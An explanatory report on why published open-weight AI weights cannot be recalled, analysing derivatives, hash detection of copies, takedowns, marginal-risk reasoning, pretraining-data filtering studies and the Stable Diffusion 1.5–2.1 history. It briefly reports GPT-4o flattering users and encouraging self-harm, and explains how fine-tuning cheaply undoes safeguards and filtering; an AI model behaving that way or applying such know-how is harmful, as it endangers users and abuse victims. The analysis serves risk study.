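# Why published AI model weights cannot be recalled, and what becomes of older versions

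## What published model weights are and why they cannot be called back

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of them, and together they determine what it produces from a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them as files, and anyone with the files and suitable software can run the model on their own machine, change it and pass it on. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

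Developers of open-weight models release new versions, which may be safer than the old ones. For example, a developer may have removed sexual images from the training data or trained the model to refuse more requests. But the old files keep working. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and people kept using it widely after successors trained on filtered data came out. Whether later action by developers, websites or governments makes people stop using an old version is an empirical question, and the answer matters a good deal when that version has weak safeguards.

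Journalists and companies often call models with published weights "open source". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developers release neither the training code nor the data. They also rank the ways of sharing a model from least to most open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own programs, or fine-tune it (train it further) through the company's service, but the weights stay with the company. Models that people can download come next. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary here, where the weights become public.

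### Checkpoints, derivatives and add-ons

Training changes a model's weights continually. A checkpoint is one saved, fixed set of those weights, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the developer releases a model to replace it, the older checkpoint becomes a superseded version. If the developer first removed unwanted material from the training data, the new model is a filtered successor. Either way, the new model is a separate file, and releasing it does not change the old one.

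A derivative is a model that someone makes from a published checkpoint. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a documentation page of the largest website for sharing models, distinguishes four sorts:

- a fine-tune, which is the checkpoint after further training;
- an adapter, a separate add-on to the checkpoint;
- a quantized version, which stores the same weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware;
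- a merge of two or more models.

Derivatives far outnumber the models they come from. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in early 2025, or 99.6 per cent of the language models there.

The most common adapter is the LoRA, a small file of adjustments to one base model. It does not contain the base model and usually does not work with a different one. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page, therefore tells people who publish a LoRA to name the exact base model and revision. This dependence also gives people with many LoRAs for an old checkpoint a reason to keep that checkpoint. In a random sample of 1,742 language-model repositories, Wang and colleagues found 388 adapters, which made up 22 per cent of the repositories but less than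 0.1 per cent of their total size.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai store and distribute model files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* studies how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. A mirror is a copy of a model that someone other than its publisher has uploaded to the same site or elsewhere.

### One file from upload to re-upload

Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, which explains where downloaded files are stored, uses a small language model called EsperBERTo-small as its example. The model's weights are in a single 321-megabyte file. This example can also illustrate what a publisher controls at each stage.

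Before the upload, the publisher controls everything, including whether to publish at all. The Chinese developer Z.AI used this control to release its model GLM-5.3 in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, says that vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through Z.AI's servers followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations.

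After uploading the file to the hosting site, the publisher still controls the page and the site's official copy. It can replace or delete the file. It can also gate the page so that users have to request access, and Hugging Face lets a publisher reject a user at any time, even one it accepted earlier. The publisher can also mark the model as out of date with the "new_version" field, which only adds a link to the newer model on the old model's page.

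A user who downloads the file receives a complete copy. If the publisher revokes that user's access the next day, the user cannot download the file again but still has the copy. A publisher that gated its page has a list of the accounts it let in and could ask their owners to delete their copies, but it could not check whether they had.

Hugging Face's software stores the downloaded file in a folder on the user's computer called the cache. Software set to use the current version of a model will fetch the publisher's latest upload the next time it goes online, so a corrected file can reach users who never thought about updating. Users can prevent this by requesting one exact revision or by turning on an offline setting, under which, according to Hugging Face, the software makes no calls to the site and reads only cached files. The cache keeps each revision in its own folder, so even a user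 who takes the update can still have the old weights.

Next the user may convert the file, often to GGUF, a format for quantized models, or merge a LoRA adapter into the base model. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model* documents a function that takes a base model and an adapter and writes a complete new model to a new folder. The base model can be a copy already on the user's disk, so the user doesn't need to contact the publisher or the hosting site. At this stage the publisher has no technical control, only whatever control its licence and the law give it.

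Last, the user uploads the result. Hugging Face suggests a separate repository for quantized versions, with a label naming the original. The uploader fills in that label, and Wang and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models lack it. The new page belongs to the uploader, so the original publisher cannot restrict access to it or delete it, and can only ask the uploader or the site to do so. Anyone who downloads from the new page can repeat these steps.

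### Recognising a copy by its hash

A hosting site can find copies of a file by using its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method for large files, gives the same 64 characters for every exact copy, whatever its name or location. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash.

Exact copies are common. Wang and colleagues hashed 5,688,779 model files on Hugging Face and found 1,182,818 duplicates. A third of repositories held at least one, often because a user had re-uploaded a popular base model unchanged. The duplicate count overstates the number of re-uploaded models, since unrelated projects can share small auxiliary files. Duplicates made up a fifth of the files but only 8 per cent of the bytes, so they were smaller on average than other files.

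Matching by hash fails after even a slight change to the file. The main formats begin with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and a different header gives a different hash even if every weight is the same. Quantizing changes the weights themselves. Further training changes them slightly; in three fine-tunes of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the differences from the original clustered tightly around zero. Someone comparing the weights would immediately see that the models are related, but could not tell this from the hashes.

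There are ways to measure the resemblance. One is to hash each block of numbers separately, which catches the blocks that a modification left alone. Another is the "bit distance" that Wang and colleagues propose. It lines up two models weight by weight, counts the binary digits that differ in each pair and takes the average:

D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights, wᵢ and ŵᵢ are the i-th weights of the two models, and H counts the differing digits. When the researchers treated any pair with a distance below 4 as related, they were right 93.5 per cent of the time. The method needs two models with the same structure and number format, so it cannot directly compare a quantized file with its original. The researchers designed it to save storage space, where an occasional mistake does little harm. A site that deleted uploads on the same evidence would misjudge about one comparison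 in fifteen. All these methods work only on files the site can access, so they cannot detect copies on private disks.

### How a hosted model differs

Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the provider can do after release: monitor use, limit it, detect and investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

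In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better one and hoped that people would switch, but it could not have recalled the copies they had already downloaded.

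Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. If a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, they therefore advise developers to turn to measures in the wider ecosystem, since no other options remain.

### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawal means ending the official distribution of a model. The publisher or hosting site takes the files down, but existing copies still work. Recall means getting the existing copies returned, deleted or disabled, though some laws define it differently. A publisher can withdraw weights in a minute, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy, including people whose names the publisher never knew.

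Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." They explain that no one can roll back all the existing copies, and that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, whereas whoever hosts a model can roll out a fix to everyone using it. They see some value in withdrawal. When sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub take a model down, some people will have trouble finding it, which is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". Motivated people can still get a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

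The evidence for that barrier is thin. The only source they cite for it is the disabled Hugging Face page of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from the forum 4chan. According to The Gradient, Hugging Face first gated the model and soon afterwards removed access altogether. By then more than 1,000 users had downloaded it, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. The case shows that a site can disable a model's page, but not how many people later looked for the model and gave up, which we would need to know to call the barrier significant.

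The claim is still plausible, because many people will try something that takes one click but won't spend an evening hunting for it. But Tse and colleagues point out that unskilled users don't have to do the difficult work themselves, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for anyone to run. Similarly, if a site takes down a model, one competent person with a copy can upload it again and make it easier for everyone else to get, unless the sites keep looking for mirrors.

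### Four things that "displacement" can mean

Displacement is a fall in the use of an older version, caused by a successor, a withdrawal, a licence or a law. People who say that a new model has "replaced" an old one, or that a site has "removed" it, may mean any of four different falls in use.

| What falls | What one would count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Official copies | Pages where the publisher still offers the files | Mirrors, derivatives and private copies |
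| New downloads | Downloads a month from sites that publish figures | One download can serve for years, and a server that starts with an empty cache may fetch the same file again and again |
| Use | People running the model, or what they make with it | Most of what happens on private machines, and derivatives under other names |
| Harmful use | Abuse that investigators can trace to the version | Abuse that nobody finds, or that leaves no trace of the model behind it |

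Measures further down the table matter more but are harder to take. One can also change without the others. After the takedown of GPT-4chan, its Hugging Face page offered no files and so had no new downloads, but more than 1,000 people could keep using the model. Or if 990 of an old image generator's 1,000 users are hobbyists who move to a better model, and the other ten stay because the old one will make abusive pictures, use falls by 99 per cent but harmful use may not fall at all. A removal might instead deter casual abusers without affecting researchers, who saved their copies long ago.

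Releasing a safer version gives people something else to download, and a removal takes away one place to download from. Licence terms and laws leave the files where they are but create legal risk for people who hold or share them. Each measure can be assessed by which of the four quantities it changes, and by how much.

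## When a surviving old version adds to risk, and when it does not

People who want to misuse a model can choose among all the versions still in circulation. If an image generator from 2022 will make sexual pictures of real people and its successor won't, they can keep using the 2022 version, and the successor's safeguards won't affect them.

The case for worrying about old versions has four steps:

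1. A developer publishes a model with weak safeguards, and people download it.
2. The developer publishes a safer successor, but the old copies still work.
3. A misuser compares the versions and uses whichever gives the wanted result most easily.
4. The new safeguard therefore stops this person only if the old version has disappeared, is much weaker than the new one, or is harder to get and run.

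Some notation makes the third step more precise. Let F be the effort of finding and running the old version, and A the effort of altering the successor until it does the same thing. A misuser who cares only about effort will spend the smaller of the two:

C = min(F, A)

Someone who wants a model without the new safeguard can either download the old version or alter the successor, so making one route slower helps little while the other is quick. Suppose that downloading the old version takes ten minutes and altering the successor takes ten hours. Making the successor ten times harder to alter changes nothing for this person, who can still get the old version in ten minutes. If hosting sites instead remove enough copies that finding the old version takes three hours, the person needs three hours. Once finding it takes more than ten hours, further removals don't help, because altering the successor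 is quicker.

### Removing 99 per cent of the copies

Suppose that n copies of a model exist and that a removal campaign eliminates each one independently with probability r. The chance that it eliminates all of them is r^n, so the chance that at least one survives is

P(some copy survives) = 1 − r^n

If a campaign has an independent 99 per cent chance of deleting each of 500 copies, the chance that at least one survives is about 99.3 per cent, and on average five remain. To push the chance of survival below 5 per cent, the campaign could miss no more than about one copy in 10,000. With 1,000 copies and the same 99 per cent success rate, the chance of deleting every copy would be about one in 23,000.

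Independence is an unrealistic assumption, though, and dropping it can raise or lower the estimated chance of survival. A hosting site that recognises a file by its hash can delete every exact copy it hosts at once. If all 500 copies were on that site and the sweep had a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance of survival would be only 1 per cent. But nobody can delete a file from a stranger's disk, so r is close to zero for a private copy, and one such copy makes survival nearly certain. Re-uploads can also add copies during the campaign.

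Private copies probably ensure that any popular model survives somewhere, but people who want a copy may not be able to find one.

### Friction

The same formula also gives the chance that someone searching for the model will find a working link. Suppose a takedown breaks 99 per cent of the links to a model and someone tries ten old links at random. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. About nine in ten such people would find no working link, even though the model has survived. This is the friction argument, and it supports the value that Bengio and colleagues see in takedowns.

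In practice, people don't search at random, because someone who finds a working link can post it on a forum, and the next person then needs only one try. How much a takedown slows people down therefore depends on how quickly sites deal with new uploads. It also depends on how much skill misuse takes, which guides and commercial services have been reducing.

People differ in persistence as well. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, argue that we shouldn't assume makers of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have the limits of an average user, because they already break the law, use sophisticated tools to trade material, and are likely to share costs. Making an old version harder to get probably does more against impulsive abuse, such as when a teenager wants to make a fake nude of a classmate. The teenager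 may give up at the first dead link, and may no longer want to make the image a week later.

### Why people choose one version over another

People also choose between versions for reasons unrelated to safety. A successor may draw people away from the old model by making better pictures. But it may also be larger and need a graphics card that many hobbyists don't own, and someone with forty LoRAs for the old model would have to find or train replacements. A successor that refuses more requests or has a stricter licence is also less useful to anyone whose plans it blocks, even if those plans are lawful.

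A hobbyist who makes fantasy landscapes loses little from a filter on sexual images, so better quality may well persuade them to switch to the new model, provided that their computer can run it. Better quality won't persuade a misuser who wants sexual images of a real person, because the filter stops the new model from making them.

But the hobbyist's choice also affects the misuser. As long as many people have lawful uses for an old version, websites have a reason to host it, programmers have a reason to keep their software compatible with it, and enthusiasts keep making add-ons, all of which keeps F low. If the hobbyists leave, the old version may become harder to find and run even if nobody removes it. A filter that damages unrelated abilities could backfire by giving lawful users a reason to stay with the old model.

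### If people can alter the successor back

In the cases so far, A, the effort of altering the successor, has been large. If anyone could instead undo the successor's safeguards in an afternoon, deleting every copy of the old version would delay a misuser by only an afternoon, so the old version's survival would add little risk.

This objection is right for many safeguards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests after pretraining, the long main phase in which it learns from its data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights, can undo existing safeguards of this sort. It also reports that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on unrelated material. Someone who adapts a model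 for an innocent purpose may therefore remove its safeguards without noticing.

A more ambitious approach is to filter the pretraining data, since a model that never sees the unwanted material should have no hidden ability for anyone to bring back. For Stable Diffusion 2, Stability AI left out images that an automated rating had marked as probably sexual. Controlled experiments on image models and language models have reached quite different conclusions about how well the effects of filtering last.

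### Filtering an image model

Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content. Removing CSAM alone isn't enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. For example, a model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Creţu and colleagues tested whether the recommendation works. They couldn't lawfully or ethically use CSAM, so they filtered out children and used a picture of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute, with "wearing glasses" in place of sexual content.

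The researchers trained two pairs of models from scratch with the design of Stable Diffusion. In each pair, one model learned from a full set of captioned images and the other from the same set without the images that a filter had flagged as showing children. Everything else was identical, including the starting weights and the order of the data. One pair used a set of 2.3 million images and the other a set of 34.3 million. Human raters then judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

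The researchers tried more than 20 ways of detecting children in images. The best caught 93.9 per cent of the images with children but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of those without. They estimate that their filter left about 9,800 images of children in the smaller set and 519,000 in the larger.

Filtering made the target harder to produce, and the children in the resulting pictures looked at least six years older, but at most 12 prompts were needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. If each prompt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k prompts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so needing 12 prompts means that a little over one in five worked. Further training removed most of the remaining protection. In one pair of models, the filtered model then needed as many prompts as the unfiltered one, and in the other it needed one more.

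A better detector would not solve the problem, because further training can teach a model what the filter removed. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They could not get the model to draw the character by prompting, but it could do so after further training. They conclude that current filtering methods offer "no protection to open-weight models".

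That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The trained pairs were much smaller projects than a commercial image generator, the substitute covers only pictures with faces, and nobody knows how good a stand-in glasses are for sexual content. But further training also succeeded in the Pokémon test, which used a real, widely distributed model and a concept entirely absent from its training data.

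Filtering also affected things that nobody wanted to remove. The filtered model trained on the larger set had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of mothers looked older and more like paintings. A less aggressive filter fixed some of these problems but caused others in the model trained on the smaller set. Side effects like these might keep lawful users on an older, unfiltered version.

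### Filtering a language model

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with text. They trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the full data and removed text related to biological threats from the data for the others. The strictest filter discarded every document containing suspicious keywords, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, a milder filter used a second program to find and keep the harmless documents among those with suspicious keywords. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

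The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge seemed unaffected.

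Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so people who adapt a filtered model for ordinary purposes are unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

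O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much protection, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing if suitable training text is at hand. Getting that text may be the real obstacle. The dataset and test questions in O'Brien's experiment cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

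The experiment has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, although a person who can find the information that way needs the model less. No defence in the study withstood every attack the researchers tried. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of a subject rather than the ability to help someone act on it.

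Later studies are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid chains that make up proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered ones got much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered ones made 99 per cent of that gain for non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent for viral ones. Yet with access to the missing data, about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering explains the resistance of O'Brien's models at all, because in their tests the filtered model's advantage could vanish or reverse.

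It may be possible to make it more expensive to train missing knowledge back into a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights then needed over 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. Nobody has shown that this factor carries over to other models. If it did, a $100 job would cost $2,000, which would put off a curious individual but hardly an organised group.

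### Why the results differ

This is partly because the models have to relearn different things. A picture of a child wearing glasses combines simple visual elements, most of which a filtered image model has already learned from other pictures. Specialised biology consists of many separate facts, and a model can't easily work out the missing ones from those it has learned.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar reason why filtering does little against toxic language. They suspect that filtering can durably remove only precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, and not general tendencies such as rudeness, which take no special knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, also see signs that filtering works better against complex harmful abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple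 ones, such as writing offensive text. The protein results fit this pattern less well, since predicting the effects of mutations is hardly a simple ability. But Maiwald and colleagues had the missing data at hand, and someone trying to misuse a model might not. Expert text on dangerous biology is harder to find than ordinary photographs.

The two groups also measured success differently. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with earlier safeguards and found a more than tenfold improvement. Creţu and colleagues compared the altered model with an unfiltered one and looked for any remaining protection. A safeguard that someone can undo for $100 may look much stronger than one that costs $5 to undo, yet still appear worthless when compared with having no safeguard.

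The objection is therefore strongest for image generators. If a little further training can undo a successor's filtering, the surviving unfiltered version saves a misuser only that training. This still helps the many people who would download a file but never train a model, because the old version works straight away. They have this advantage only until somebody else alters the successor and uploads the result. An old version matters more when it contains specialised knowledge that its successor lacks, because the misuser doesn't have to collect the data.

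### Marginal risk

Someone who wants to misuse a model can also turn to one from another developer. If O is the effort of using the easiest such model, the formula becomes C = min(F, A, O), and the old version makes misuse easier only if F is smaller than both A and O. This is marginal-risk reasoning, which means judging a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a framework for open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

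1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Examine the defences that would exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was insufficient to show how much risk open models add. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the answer was still unclear.

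By this framework, withdrawing an old image generator takes very little away from misusers if ten similar ones remain easy to get. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they add that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, since people may later train the model further and weaken its protections, so they recommend setting triggers for new evaluations.

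Most critics of marginal risk focus on the baseline, the situation the analyst compares the model with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports the general approach but points out that the baseline may or may not include current AI systems, or the company's own in particular. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The choice has a large effect, because a model that helps a novice a lot compared with the technology of 2023 may give almost no help compared with last month's best open model.

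The permanence of published weights makes this problem worse. A hosted model drops out of the baseline when its provider switches it off, but a published one can stay there indefinitely. A developer could therefore cite its own earlier release, which it can't take back, as a reason the next one adds little risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this way of judging open-weight releases, calling it a "slippery slope".

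Small increases also add up. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 5 per cent over the previous level, the total rises by 63 per cent, though no single release looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to slowly boiling a frog, and says that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could grow this way undetected.

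GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes company policies that permit weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to use such comparisons to justify a release. If every company reasons like this, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A LessWrong forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that judging releases by marginal risk lets each developer worry only about the risk it adds.

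Suppose that two old image generators are equally easy to get and equally good at making abusive pictures. Withdrawing only one would change nothing, because misusers could use the other, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Withdrawing both would help, but each developer could truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, and both models would stay up. Marginal risk correctly predicts the effect of withdrawing one model, but it is a poor guide for a government or a group of companies that could act on both at once.

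### When stronger models replace old ones

Old versions may also fall out of use simply because better ones come out. Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so an open model soon has stronger open rivals. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that two other open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. Someone who wanted help with practical biology from an open model therefore had at least three recent options and little reason to use an older one.

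This kind of displacement need not make anyone safer. Suppose that 100 misusers rely on an old model and 5 per cent succeed in doing harm. A stronger model with equally weak safeguards comes out, 90 of them switch, and 20 per cent of those 90 succeed. Misuse of the old model has fallen by 90 per cent, but the expected number of successes has risen from 5 to 18.5. Tse and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1 as a real example of how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around a model's safeguards.

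How quickly an old model loses its value to misusers also depends on the kind of harm. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws it can find, so attackers will keep wanting a better one. A fake sexual image only has to convince people, and a model that could make convincing ones when it was released can still make them now. Old image generators may therefore stay dangerous for much longer than old language models, especially if they run on cheap hardware and have many add-ons.

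## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the filtered versions that followed it

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the description, until an image appears. Several organisations built it. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* from Stability AI, a London startup, credited the work mainly to Patrick Esser of Runway, which makes AI tools for video, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, whose research group was formerly called CompVis. Stability AI paid for the extra computing power, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*.

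The first public version of Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with weak safeguards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an effectively unenforceable licence and a separate program that blocked sexual images after the model had made them. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch that program off. The training images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that contained a lot of pornography and, as researchers later found, some CSAM.

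Version 1.5 followed in October. Its developers trained an earlier checkpoint, 1.2, for another 595,000 steps, according to a mirror's copy of the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Version 1.4 was already public, and *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) gives longer training as the only difference between the two, so 1.5 added no new safeguards.

### The takedown request

Runway, not Stability AI, published the weights of 1.5 on Hugging Face. The edit history of Runway's page (2022) begins on 20 October.

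Stability AI objected almost immediately. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c reported that Stability AI had asked for a takedown and called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed, said it was waiting for a formal legal request, and invited both companies to explain themselves publicly.

Runway's chief executive replied in the same thread that there had been no breach, said the new version continued research that Runway had helped publish, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". A user then reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, had announced on Discord that the company was dropping the request. Hugging Face confirmed that Stability AI's lawyers had reversed it and closed the thread.

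The takedown would probably have failed even if Stability AI had persisted. One commenter joked about downloading the whole repository while reading the argument, and another had already adapted a demo so that people could run the new model on Google's servers.

Stability AI later gave much the same account as Runway of who had released each version. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI (2024) told the US government that CompVis had released version 1.0, Runway had released 1.5, and its own releases began with 2.0. It added that Runway maintained the page for 1.5. Stability AI had made the safer successors but did not control the page of the model it wanted to replace, so it could not delete the files there or add a link to the newer version.

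### Why Stability AI had held 1.5 back

Commenters in the thread complained that Stability AI had been promising the release for weeks. Several blamed the delay on Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) recounts that on 22 September Eshoo had asked the National Security Advisor and the White House science office to restrict access to open image models, citing Stable Diffusion.

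The dates fit this explanation, since Runway released 1.5 four weeks after Eshoo's letter. One commenter had guessed, hours earlier, that Stability AI was looking for a way to make celebrity pornography harder to produce. But these explanations come from users, and Stability AI did not discuss the delay when it announced the next two versions.

Holding back 1.5 could have had only a limited effect, because 1.4 was already public and people had quickly learned to disable its filter. The same commenter predicted that fewer people would upgrade if Stability AI restricted future versions. Another expected that a model trained without nudity would also get worse at other things, because it would learn less about bodies. Both already opposed filtering, but Stability AI tested their predictions within five weeks.

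### Filtering the training data for 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late November 2022. It trained the model from scratch on part of LAION-5B, after using a classifier to remove pornography. The classifier estimates the probability that an image is unsafe, a score called punsafe. For 2.0, the company discarded images that scored above 0.1, a threshold that Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes as "conservative".

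A threshold that low throws away many harmless pictures. Suppose the scores are accurate, so that one in five images with a score of 0.2 is pornographic. The filter still discards the four in five that are harmless. It is also much more likely to wrongly discard a photograph of someone at the beach than one of a cathedral.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the new dataset improved images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in it, so users had to work harder to get equally good pictures of people.

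Mostaque explained the filtering as protection against child abuse. He argued that an open model could not safely contain both images of children and NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning mostly sexual) images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as saying that developers had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". Creţu and colleagues later tested the first option, removing images of children.

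The filter reduced sexual output but did not end it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that 2.0 could still generate nudity. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared successive versions and found that 1.5 consistently produced many unsafe images, while 2.1 produced less explicit images when given explicit prompts.

### A new text encoder

In version 2.0, Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers that guide image generation. It switched from OpenAI's CLIP, used in versions 1.4 and 1.5, to OpenCLIP, which the non-profit LAION had developed with Stability AI's support.

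The two encoders learned from different collections of captioned images, so they represent the same words differently. A user might have spent weeks learning which phrases gave 1.5's pictures a particular look, but in 2.0 the same phrases could have a different effect or very little effect. A user who tried 2.0 at its launch reported that prompting was "very different from before" in the thread *Stable Diffusion v2* on the forum of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning.

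The best-known loss was "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a phrase users often added to prompts to imitate a fantasy artist. When it stopped working, many users assumed that Stability AI had removed Rutkowski's pictures from the training data. Mostaque denied this and said that OpenAI's encoder, unlike LAION's, had learned from a private dataset containing many celebrities and artists. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, still thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI wanted to avoid lawsuits. A filter for pornography does not explain the loss of Rutkowski's style, which was not pornographic.

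### The protests and version 2.1

Users accused Stability AI of censorship. According to The Decoder, a community called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money on Kickstarter for image models without such restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain things.

Mostaque replied that anyone who missed the sexual images could fine-tune the model to put them back. He compared the released model to a pizza base that people could add their own toppings to. This may have reassured hobbyists, but it weakened the case for the filter, because the people Mostaque wanted to stop could also train nudity back in.

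Stability AI gave way on the filter in about two weeks. Version 2.1, released on 7 December, raised the punsafe threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, so an image was dropped only if the classifier rated it almost certain to be unsafe. Stability AI said that the new filter still removed adult content while making fewer mistakes. That description was generous, because the filter kept images that its own classifier rated as 90 per cent likely to be unsafe.

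But 2.1 continued the training of an earlier model. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the standard-resolution version was trained for 1.4 million steps on the strictly filtered images, then 220,000 on the looser set. The looser set therefore accounted for under 14 per cent of the steps, and for about 8 per cent in the higher-resolution version, based on figures from the same card. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) treated 2.1 as a model retrained on filtered data and found that it still generated nudity.

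Stability AI kept the new encoder, though it said that 2.1 brought back many of the old prompts.

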